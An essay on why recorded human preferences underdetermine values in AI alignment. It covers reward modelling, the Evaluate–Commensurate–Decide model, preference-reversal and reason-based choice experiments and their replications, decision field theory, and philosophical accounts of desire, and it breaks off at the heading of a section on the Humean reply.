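# Preferences Built from Reasons: Modelling the Evaluative Concepts behind Human Choices

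## Why a record of preferences does not say what people value

AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in line with what people value. Most alignment methods use people's preferences as a guide to their values. People compare two outputs of a system and pick the better one, and developers train the system to produce more of what people picked. A rival view holds that people form preferences for reasons, and that those reasons use concepts such as honesty, health or cruelty. On this view, a system needs a model of those concepts as well as a record of people's choices to learn what they value. The view draws on moral philosophy, the psychology of decision-making and machine learning.

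Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, illustrate the difference with two chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compare replies and write down the reasons for their choices. A user had typed the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply was an apology for not speaking "whatever language that is", with a request to rephrase in English. The other, longer reply opened with a line about respectful conversation, picked out "flurk" and "glooben" as the unfamiliar words, and ended with a request for context. The annotator preferred the longer reply.

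The annotator's stated reason for choosing the longer reply was its tone. It asked its question considerately, while the short one came across as "a little snarky" and its request for English seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice would probably guess that the annotator preferred the detail, and a developer who trusted that guess would train a chatbot to be thorough instead of training it not to brush people off. Bell and colleagues conclude that preference annotations underdetermine principles, since the same choice fits several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. They picked the pair by hand as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such a guess would be wrong.

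### From choices to a reward model

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the word can mean a disposition to choose something, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. A click in an annotation tool could express any of these.

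Economists typically infer people's preferences from their choices. If a person takes an apple when an orange was also on offer, they infer that the person prefers the apple. Preferences inferred this way are called revealed preferences. Economists then represent these preferences by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and model the person as choosing whatever has the highest expected utility (the average utility over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 justifies this second step by showing that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, then some utility function represents them. The theorem applies to any ranking that obeys the axioms, regardless of where the ranking came from.

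Real people are not that consistent, so machine-learning researchers usually add noise. In the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U])$, where $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is the expected utility of that choice. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person approaches always taking the best option. With exactly two options, and $\beta$ folded into the scale of the numbers, this rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as the basis of the standard reward model:

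$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of option $i$, and the left-hand side is the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$. The right-hand side is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a chance of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these chances unchanged, because they depend only on the gap.

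A reward model is a model that gives each option such a number. For chatbots, developers typically take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and reply, and train the whole model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ across the dataset. Economists will recognise a binary logit model here, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Training the reward model is the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then train the reward model, and finally optimise the language model to write replies with high reward. Among related methods, direct preference optimization fits the same comparisons through an implicit reward difference, without a separate reward model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from observed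 behaviour.

RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers increasingly use automatic checks where answers are plainly right or wrong. According to Lambert, preference training mostly handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The flurk pair belongs in that category.

Much of what annotators record doesn't reach the reward model. Lambert reports that in one early Anthropic project, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes on the conversation, but the researchers reduced the comparison to a binary signal for training. The flurk annotator wrote that the longer reply was only "slightly better", but the loss above gives that preference the same weight as an emphatic one.

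The reason drops out too, and a toy calculation (with invented numbers) shows why this matters. Suppose a reward model scores replies on just two features, considerate tone and detail, and suppose the longer flurk reply is ahead by one unit on each. Compare three possible settings of the weights, first on the flurk pair and then on a new pair, in which a kind but brief reply competes with a curt but thorough one:

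| Weight on tone | Weight on detail | Chance of preferring the longer flurk reply | Chance of preferring the kind, brief reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three settings fit the recorded choice equally well, and they disagree completely about the next one.

Collecting more comparisons can help. If the dataset has enough pairs in which tone and detail don't vary together, fitting will determine their weights without anyone having to ask for a reason. This is presumably part of why reward models work as well as they do. But it depends on the data containing such pairs, and on the model having something like the right features to begin with. Verbosity is a known bias in preference data, though Lambert counts it among the easier ones to detect and mitigate.

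The formula can also be read more modestly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, the Bradley–Terry model does not imply that human values are literally scalar. The reward stands for whatever aspects of a reply the annotators were responding to, on the kinds of replies they saw. On this reading, the model is a reasonable local approximation, but problems arise with other kinds of replies, where it matters which aspects the annotators were responding to.

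### Reasons, and the concepts in them

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an option. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which a person acts on, from normative reasons, which actually count for or against the option. The flurk annotator's motivating reason was the snarky tone. The annotator's note doesn't show whether tone should outweigh detail in a reply to a confusing message, which is a question about normative reasons.

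Reasons of this sort use evaluative concepts, which people apply to judge something good or bad in some respect. Some of these concepts are thin, such as good, bad, right and ought. Others are thick, and *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) lists kind, courageous, tactful, selfish and cruel among them. To apply a thick concept is to evaluate something and also describe it substantially. *Thick Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that calling Max good praises him but hardly describes him, while calling Jane courageous praises her and describes her as willing to face risk.

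On this division, "preferable" is about as thin as a concept can be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference expresses only that one option is better than another, and that utility, which represents preference, is just as thin. Calling the short flurk reply "dismissive" condemns it and also describes what was wrong with it, so a person who understands the word knows what to look for in the next reply, even on an unrelated subject.

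### The Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main claim is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, a process psychologists have studied in experiments. They conclude that AI researchers should learn evaluative concepts as "input features" to human decision-making. Without these concepts, they argue, a system is unlikely to predict how someone's preferences extend to new options in ways that the person would endorse.

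The simplest way to account for values would be to keep the utility function and define it over features such as helpfulness or aesthetic quality. *Preferences Built from Reasons* sees considerable merit in this approach but considers it inadequate. A utility function always gives a complete ranking, even where people find their values incomparable, and it contains no justification for the trade-offs. The paper also doubts that concepts like helpfulness can be read directly off an option, as features can. It instead proposes a three-stage model of human decisions called Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide (ECD).

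The Evaluate stage takes the set of options and scores or ranks them with a separate procedure for each evaluative concept, producing one valuation per concept. These procedures can be elaborate. For example, judging whether an action is helpful requires estimating what the other person is trying to do and whether the action aided it. The flurk annotator found both replies polite, so they tied on politeness, and found the longer one more open in tone. If the annotator had also cared about brevity, the short reply would have ranked first on that concept.

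The Commensurate stage combines those valuations, where possible, into a single preference ordering or a single value for each option. The result depends on context. It may include justifications for the trade-offs, and it may leave some pairs of options unranked, in which case the person has incomplete preferences.

In the Decide stage, the person uses that ordering, including any gaps in it, to choose an action or a general policy for acting that approximately satisfies the preferences. Here, the annotator marks the longer reply. A Bradley–Terry model has only that mark as data, and fits one number per reply directly to it.

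Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention multi-objective reinforcement learning as one existing method for building such a model. Each option gets a list of rewards, one per concept. The commensuration step might rank the concepts in strict order of priority, or maximise some while keeping others within set limits, and an ordinary planning or learning algorithm then selects an option. One could in principle infer the concepts from people's decisions, but the group suspects that decisions alone carry too little information. It suggests also using language models, which seem to have learned a good deal about how people use evaluative words.

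ECD describes how people's reasons and values lead to decisions, and is not a design for AI systems. An AI system could use such a model to understand a person without making its own choices that way. People need not go through all three stages for every decision, because experience and learning can store the result of a stage. Someone can then act from habit without explicitly representing any values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that one can still make sense of the habit in light of the person's values.

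The second qualification is surely true of people, but it makes the model harder to test, because a defender can attribute any choice that shows no trace of separate evaluations to habit. A real test would require saying in advance which choices people deliberate about. It would be unfair to expect that test from the paper, which is explicitly a broad critical review and research agenda with relatively brief arguments. The closest thing to such a test involves a simpler model. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes a two-stage account of pairwise choice, in which people first simplify or transform the individual features of each option and then apply a rule that aggregates the results. Fitted to people's decisions about kidney allocation, the model predicted about as well as other modelling approaches or better. That is mildly encouraging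 for models with stages, but this model's first stage starts from features that the researchers supply, so it doesn't have to determine whether something is fair or cruel.

Some critics of preference-based alignment reject the diagnosis altogether. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that the deeper problem is the preferences themselves. Even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societal dysfunction, so AI systems need a non-negotiable floor that rules many of them out. A perfect ECD model of someone with vicious preferences would explain those preferences very well but leave open whether a machine should help satisfy them. This is a fair point, but not really an objection to a descriptive model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address it elsewhere in their paper by proposing that AI systems follow normative standards that suit their social roles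 and that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

### How alignment papers treat values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to count how often researchers let preferences stand in for values. They started from four heavily cited papers on training models with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and threw out those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two members of the team read each paper and filled in a rubric of 13 questions, such as whether the paper defines value and whether it uses utility maximization.

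By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Most papers (82%) use preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% start from principles. Utility maximization appears, explicitly or implicitly, in 87%.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The paper's text puts overall agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the percentages in its table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The 79% is therefore a rough estimate. Agreement was better on preferences versus principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. It was only 53% on whether a paper's treatment of values is "thin" or "thick". The team uses these terms as anthropologists do, with "thick" meaning situated in a social context.

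The sampling matters more than the agreement rates. A collection of papers that cite the founding work on human feedback was bound to be full of preferences and reward maximization, and Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising for that reason. They also took the critique by Zhi-Xuan's group as one of their starting points, so they did not discover the same problem independently. The missing definitions are harder to explain by the sampling. A paper that cites RLHF work can still define values, and the team kept these papers because values were supposed to be their central concern.

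## How preferences take shape while people choose

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' claim that people construct their preferences comes from psychology, where some of the earliest evidence for it came from studies of gambling. If someone already has a ranking of two bets in mind, any sensible way of asking for it should produce the same ranking. In 1971 two psychologists found two questions that often produced opposite rankings.

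### The bet people choose and the bet they price higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with about the same expected value. The "P bet" in each pair offered a high probability of a modest win, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a bigger win, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth just under $4 on average.

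In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, though no money changed hands. The students picked the P bet about half the time but gave the $ bet the higher price 88% of the time. In total, 127 students (73%) reversed their preference in every pair where they had picked the P bet, pricing the $ bet higher.

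Carelessness can't explain these reversals. Students picked the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of cases, but made the opposite reversal in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a model in which each student has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it. To fit the data from their three experiments, $p(1-p)$ had to be between 0.27 and 0.32, where $p$ is the probability of truly preferring the P bet. This is impossible, because $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25. The students weren't indifferent either. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average was about 3 whether or not they later reversed.

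The second experiment used 49 pairs and asked for buying prices, which made reversals less common. It also gave the best evidence about their cause. When the $ bet had the larger possible loss, students picked the P bet 73% of the time, compared with 34% when the P bet had the larger loss. The size of the loss had no such effect on prices, and the size of the win affected prices but not choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

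In the third experiment, 14 students took part one at a time, answered each question three times, and played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Six students reversed whenever they had picked a P bet, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then tried to talk these 11 out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after hearing about a "money pump", in which the experimenter could sell them the $ bet at their own price, swap it for the P bet they said they preferred, buy that back at its lower price, and repeat until they had no points left. The other two refused to change anything. One student explained that his view of the $ bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

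A sample of fourteen is small, but the effect has held up well. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets with negative expected value. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that it came from weak incentives or poor experimental design, but they found it as well.

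### Choosing a parent, rejecting a parent

Starting from the amount to win is a habit of calculation that hardly involves reasons. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed that people facing a hard choice look for reasons to settle and justify it, and that the reasons they think of depend on the question.

In their best-known example, the researchers asked 170 people to imagine serving on a jury that must give one parent sole custody of a child. Parent A has average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B has an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work travel and minor health problems. Half the people said which parent should get custody, and the other half said which should be denied it.

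When asked which parent to award custody to, 64% chose Parent B, and when asked which to deny it to, 55% chose Parent B. These percentages should add up to 100, because denying custody to one parent means awarding it to the other, but they add up to 119. Shafir and colleagues attribute this to compatibility, meaning that people look for positive features when they choose and for negative ones when they reject, and Parent B, the "enriched" option, has more of both.

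People's choices between two holiday spots also depended on how the question was asked. Of 172 people, half said which spot they preferred and half said which of two reservations they would cancel. Spot A was average in every respect, while Spot B had gorgeous beaches, lots of sunshine and an ultra-modern hotel, but very cold water, strong winds and no nightlife. Of those asked which they preferred, 67% picked Spot B, but only 52% of those asked which to cancel kept it.

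These results have been harder to reproduce than the gambling ones. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2018 attempt by the Many Labs 2 collaboration that found a small effect in the opposite direction for the custody case. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) gave all eight of Shafir's original problems to 1,026 people online. The original pattern appeared in two problems, both about lotteries, and was reversed in two others. The remaining four, including the custody and holiday cases, showed no effect.

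Shafir and Cheek (2024) accept in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* that the original wording no longer works, and they attribute this to changes in what the features mean to people. When they asked people to rate each feature from −5 to 5, Parent A, who was meant to be neutral, now looked good, with "relatively stable social life" scoring 2.62. They wrote two new versions of the case with a more neutral Parent A, and the pattern came back.

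| Scenario | Study | People | Chose enriched option | Rejected enriched option | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody, original | Shafir and colleagues | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Custody, original | Chandrashekar and colleagues | 1,026 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| Custody, first new version | Shafir and Cheek | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Custody, second new version | Shafir and Cheek | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119% |
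| Holiday, original | Shafir and colleagues | 172 | 67% | 48% | 115% |
| Holiday, original | Chandrashekar and colleagues | 1,026 | 44.4% | 51.4% | 95.8% |

The new versions show that the effect occurs for at least some pairs of options. The historical explanation is harder to check because the feature ratings from the original study no longer exist.

Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for accentuation, the psychologist Douglas Wedell's hypothesis that people feel more need to justify choosing something than rejecting something, so choosing magnifies whatever difference they already see. This fits the problems in which the effect reversed. For example, only 9% voted for the enriched political candidate when choosing, but 29% kept that candidate when rejecting. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than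 compatibility* (2024) also supports this hypothesis. However, magnifying a difference shouldn't turn a majority into a minority, and in the first new custody case the enriched parent was awarded custody 71% of the time but avoided being denied it only 43% of the time. Shafir and Cheek think compatibility and accentuation both contribute, along with simple response errors.

### A model of a choice in progress

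The options on offer can affect a choice as much as the question does. Shafir and colleagues describe an experiment in which 36% of one group chose an elegant Cross pen over $6 in cash. A second group could also choose a clearly worse pen. Hardly anyone chose it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46%. This is called the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option draws people to a similar but better one. The difference between the pen groups was only marginally significant, but in a similar experiment with microwave ovens, adding an inferior oven raised the share choosing a similar but better one from 43% to 60%.

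In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it falls between two others. People split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one, but when a $470 camera was added, 57% chose the $240 model. Both effects are a problem for a model that gives each option a fixed value, since under such a model adding an option should never raise another option's share.

Multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), which the psychologists Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 2001, tries to explain such effects by modelling the deliberation itself. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, use it to build artificial agents that make trade-offs as people do. They illustrate it with a student choosing lunch. The student scores each dish on two attributes:

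| | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 5 |
| Burrito | 5 | 1 |
| Vegetable pasta | 2 | 3 |

At each moment the student attends to just one attribute, picked at random, with probability 0.55 for taste and 0.45 for health. Each dish then gets a valence, which is its score on that attribute minus the average score of the other dishes. When the student thinks about taste, the burrito gets $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$, the salad gets −2.5 and the pasta gets −1. When the student thinks about health, the salad gets 3, the burrito −3 and the pasta 0. Preferences start at zero and accumulate:

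$$P(t+1) = S\,P(t) + V(t+1)$$

Here $P$ lists the current preferences and $V$ the valences. The matrix $S$ carries preferences over from one step to the next. It keeps 0.9 of each dish's previous preference and subtracts a little in proportion to the preference for similar dishes, an effect called lateral inhibition. Suppose the student thinks about taste first and health second. The burrito leads with 3.5 after the first step, but after the second the salad leads with 0.79, followed by the burrito at 0.15 and the pasta at −0.82. The student's choice therefore depends on when deliberation stops, which can be after a fixed time or when the preference for one dish reaches a threshold.

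A small invented example shows how MDFT produces the attraction effect. Take the burrito and the salad, with equal attention to taste and health, and replace the pasta with a stale burrito that scores 4 on taste and 0 on health. The average valence is 0.5 for the fresh burrito, 0.5 for the salad and −1 for the stale burrito. Let the two burritos inhibit each other with strength 0.05, and let the salad be too different to be involved. On average, the preferences then develop like this:

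| Step | Fresh burrito | Salad | Stale burrito |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −1.93 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.36 | −2.78 |
| Long run | 13.3 | 5.0 | −16.7 |

The fresh burrito becomes the preferred option because the preference for its neighbour is negative. Inhibition subtracts a fraction of that negative number from the preference for the fresh burrito, which raises it.

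The compromise effect is harder to explain. Suppose three cameras score (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) on quality and cheapness, again with equal attention. All three have an average valence of zero, so none gains a lead on average. Under the equation above, the middle camera would stay at zero and one of the extremes would always be ahead of it. The original theory also adds random noise to the valences to represent attributes the modeller left out, and the effect depends on this noise.

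The middle camera is similar to both extremes, which are too far apart to inhibit each other. Suppose noise has put the middle camera at 2 and each extreme at −1. With the same inhibition of 0.05, these become 1.9 and −1.0 at the next step, before new valences come in. The middle camera's lead shrinks from 3 to 2.9, rather than to 2.7 as it would without inhibition. When the middle camera falls behind, its deficit also lasts longer, but the two extremes are then ahead together and split the wins. If the noise is much larger than the swings of attention, the middle camera wins about 40% of long deliberations and each extreme about 30%. This symmetric example can't reach the 57% in the camera experiment.

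### Whether reasons do the work

MDFT produces both effects without representing reasons, using scores, wandering attention and inhibition between similar options. *Reason-Based Choice*, by de Clippel and Eliaz, derives the same two effects from bargaining between a person's conflicting selves. Context effects therefore show that preferences depend on how a choice is presented, but they don't show that reasons produce those preferences.

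Shafir and colleagues cite more specific evidence from Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). Simonson found that people thinking aloud mention the inferior option or the safety of the middle one, and that the attraction effect grows when people expect to justify their decisions to others. Having to justify a decision doesn't change how similar the options are, so the basic MDFT equations don't predict this increase.

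Their most direct test uses cases where people would do the same thing for different reasons. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Among those told they had passed, 54% bought it, compared with 57% of those told they had failed. A third group would not learn the result until after the offer expired. Only 32% bought the holiday, while 61% paid $5 to postpone the decision until they knew. The holiday is a reward after a pass and a consolation after a fail, so students who don't know the result don't yet have either reason to buy it.

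In a gambling version, students first played a gamble that won $200 or lost $100. Most accepted a second gamble if they knew they had won (69%) or knew they had lost (59%), but only 36% accepted without knowing. As a control, the researchers added $400 to both outcomes of the first gamble, so that everyone was ahead and had the same reason to play again. The drop disappeared, with 73% accepting without knowing, compared with 75% and 69% of those who knew. The control is a clever way to vary reasons without changing the second gamble, but it is less informative than it looked, because when Ziano and colleagues repeated the original studies with 890 people in 2021, they reproduced the Hawaii result but not the gambling one.

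Shafir and colleagues also define "reason" loosely, as any factor or motive that affects a decision, whether or not the person recognises it. They avoid relying on people's own accounts, which are sometimes false, but admit that almost anything can count as a reason after the fact. Zhi-Xuan's group needs a narrower definition, limited to reasons that use concepts such as honesty or health. The Hawaii result fits that definition, since reward and consolation are evaluative ideas. So does Dietrich and List's formal theory, in which preferences change when different properties come to matter. But none of these experiments measured which concepts people applied.

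### Discovered preferences

Some researchers accept most of the experimental results but deny that people make up their preferences on the spot. Plott, whose 1979 experiments had failed to get rid of preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. On this view, people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them, and their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive. Few undergraduates have ever priced a lottery ticket, so their first attempts may be a poor guide to what they would want after practice.

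There is good evidence that experience removes some anomalies. The economist John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles and offered to swap it for the other. Ordinary visitors mostly kept whatever they had received, but professional dealers swapped about as often as one would expect if ownership made no difference. In 1996 James Cox and Grether found that after five rounds of an auction with feedback, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the lopsided pattern of reversals disappeared.

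People whose choices become consistent with practice don't necessarily discover preferences they already had, though. In repeated auctions, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids drifted towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds, so the market itself can produce the consistency. Many decisions that matter for alignment, such as a jury's decision about custody of a child, also have no market and no second round.

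Simonson, who had helped write *Reason-based choice*, argued in 2008 that his field had overstated how much people construct their preferences as they choose. He suggested that people also have inherent preferences, which don't come from the context and may lie dormant until people encounter the right object. A shopper who can't judge pillows may pick "medium" because it sounds like a safe compromise, but will know after a night's sleep whether the pillow is comfortable. This seems right, and it limits what the experiments can show. They mostly use options that are close in overall value, such as bets with equal expected values, so they don't show that a change of wording could make people prefer cruelty to kindness.

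### When the system asks the question

For close calls, at least, asking can help form the preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw the consequence for AI: a system that asks people what they prefer is also influencing the answer. They describe the interaction with one transition rule:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim \mathbb{P}(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

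Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's preferences and $b$ the person's beliefs, while $a$ is the system's action and $m$ is how the system presents information, frames options or asks for input. A standard reward model treats $\theta$ as fixed and has no $m$. In the custody experiment, the parents stay the same and only $m$ changes, from "award" to "deny".

Kanwal and Tran think a system's influence on a person's preferences can't be eliminated, so they propose five constraints on it. One compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference and the change at any one step. The others concern conflict between the person's wants and values, whether the person endorses the result afterwards, factual errors, and keeping options open under uncertainty. The proposal is a sketch with no experiments,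 and it leaves open how to measure the distance between preferences, how large the caps should be, and which baseline to use.

Choosing a baseline is especially awkward for elicitation. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for others. But if a person has no settled view about the two parents until someone asks, not asking leaves nothing to compare the answer with, and any question has to be worded in some way that could affect the answer.

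It's also unclear how long the influence lasts. The experiments on bets and parents show that the way a question is asked can change the answer, but they don't show that people go on wanting something different afterwards. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A chatbot that asks the same person for preferences every day could have a larger effect than a single survey, but testing this would require a separate study.

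Developers can already check how much their data depends on how the question is asked. They could have annotators pick the better of two replies, and on another day have them score each reply separately or say which one to discard. If the rankings agree, developers can reasonably treat them as preferences the annotators really have. If the rankings disagree, a reward model trained on one format would learn the reverse of the ranking that the other format produces.

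## Whether desires rest on reasons

The experiments on bets and parents suggest that people often look for reasons while they choose, but the results can't show that a preference has to rest on a reason. Someone could accept them all and still hold that people just want some things more than others, and reason only about how to get them. Philosophers have argued over this for centuries. Much of the modern debate is about two odd examples, a man who wants a saucer of mud and a man who turns on radios.

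### The mud and the radios

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he replies that he just wants it. Anscombe thought his listeners would keep trying to find out what he saw in it. Mud might symbolise something for him, or he might find it delightful. If he insisted that it was nothing of that sort, they would no longer know what he meant by "want".

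Anscombe's requirement is fairly lenient. As Bond quotes it in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), the man has to see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be mistaken about the mud, but what he thinks he sees in it must really be one of the many forms of good. If he believes that mud packs cure arthritis, his wish makes sense even if they do nothing, because relief from pain is a real good. Gosling explains in *Desirability Characterisations* that, on her view, it is pointless or impossible to keep asking the man why he wants something once his answer presents it as desirable, for example by saying that the mud will ease the pain in his joints.

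In a 1993 example from Warren Quinn, which Smithies and Weiss quote at length in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, the person doesn't even claim to want something. Quinn imagines being in a state that consists only of a disposition to try to turn on any radio he sees is off, other things being equal. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. The disposition isn't a reflex, since Smithies and Weiss assume that he would enter a room because he believed it had radios in it, and stay out if he believed they were wired to explosives. Quinn concludes that the state may help to explain causally why he turns on a radio, but "it does not make the act sensible".

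Put together, the two cases support an argument like this:

1. A choice makes sense, and has something to be said for it, only if the person sees something good in the option or in what it leads to.
2. Someone can have a disposition to choose an option without seeing anything good in it.
3. So a disposition to choose doesn't by itself make a choice intelligible or justify it.
4. A preference that consists only of a disposition to choose therefore does neither.

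A desire can be intelligible without being justified. Anscombe asked when we can understand someone as wanting a thing at all, while Quinn asked whether the radio man has any normative reason to act as he does. We can understand why the man with arthritis wants mud, but if mud packs are useless, nothing about the mud in fact counts in favour of getting it.

Quinn offered no argument for his verdict and relied on readers to share it. Smithies and Weiss try to supply one. They focus on subjective reasons, which concern what it makes sense to do given the information one has. Their principle is that a person has such a reason only if it would be rational, on reflection alone, to believe that he has it. When the radio man thinks it over, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't enjoy flicking switches, and isn't helping anybody. He could learn about his disposition only by watching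 himself, and the fact that he keeps doing something doesn't count in favour of doing it, so by their principle he has no reason to do it.

This improves on bare intuition, but the principle is disputed. One objection is that it starts a regress, because a reason to act requires a reason to believe that one has it, and so on. Smithies and Weiss accept the regress but call it harmless, because people don't have to form every belief they have reason to form.

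### Desires as responses to value

If a disposition to act isn't enough, a theory of desire has to say what else is involved. T. M. Scanlon thought the radio man's urge was bizarre because it "completely lacks this evaluative element". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Scanlon held that a person desires something if their attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. Someone who wants to see an old friend, for example, keeps thinking of the conversations they'd have. Scanlon also recognised desires that motivate action, and treated these as judgments about what one has reason to do.

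The account of attention seems right about many desires but incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game. Her attention goes to reasons for wanting a win, but also to news about the game and to people discussing it.

A related group of theories links desire to goodness. The simplest version equates desiring something with believing it good. David Lewis used decision theory to show that if a rational person is motivated to make something true exactly to the extent that she believes it good, inconsistencies follow, because rational people revise beliefs and desires in different ways. Several philosophers have since reformulated the thesis to avoid this result. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid it by treating a desire as something like a perception of goodness instead of a belief. On their view, a person who believes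 that a dentist's appointment is good doesn't desire it unless it also seems good to her.

In *Instrumental Rationality*, Joseph Raz (2005) assumes that facts about the value of actions are reasons for or against them. If a walk would be good for someone's back, that fact is a reason to take it, whether or not the person feels like walking. In *Reasons*, Raz connects this to motivation with the thesis that acting with an intention or purpose is acting for what appears to be a reason. The thesis allows for mistakes, and it does not cover things people do automatically, such as scratching their heads. The radio man is hard to place because he plans his route to the radios like someone with a purpose, but can give no more reason for turning them on than a man can for scratching his head.

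In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value things in different ways, such as loving, respecting, admiring or using them, and that each way has its own standards for how to feel and act. She rejected the idea that valuing is one attitude that varies only in strength. One can admire a rival's chess without wanting the rival's company. A person might also pay the same amount to keep a laptop or a late grandmother's letters, but accept an exact replacement only for the laptop. A single number for how much the person wants each thing doesn't capture that difference.

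### Preference as a total evaluation

These are theories of desire and value, but a preference is more specific because it compares options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they rank alternatives as the person understands them, and total because they reflect everything that affects the person's choice apart from beliefs and constraints. If Jill ranks two films by how much she would enjoy them, and separately by how much her uncle would, she has two partial rankings. Her preference is the ranking that combines both considerations with any others that affect her choice.

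On this definition a preference is a sort of conclusion, though Jill needn't have thought hard to reach it. Hausman allows that a total ranking can be ignorant, hasty or based partly on whim. He also denies that people could produce the complete and consistent rankings assumed in economic models, since that would take a superhuman amount of weighing.

Hausman's definition also separates preference from choice. A diner who wrongly thinks the fish has run out may order soup while preferring fish. People also have preferences about things they will never get to choose, like the outcome of an opponent's move in a game. To infer someone's preferences from their choices, an observer has to assume something about their beliefs.

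Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), rejects Hausman's definition and argues that preferences in economics don't need an explicit definition of this kind, though he thinks Hausman has produced a useful model of the theory. Even if Hausman is right, his definition doesn't settle whether desires rest on reasons. Under it, a preference sums up whatever affects Jill's choice, whether those things are judgments of value or just more desires, so a follower of Hume could accept it in full.

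### The Humean reply

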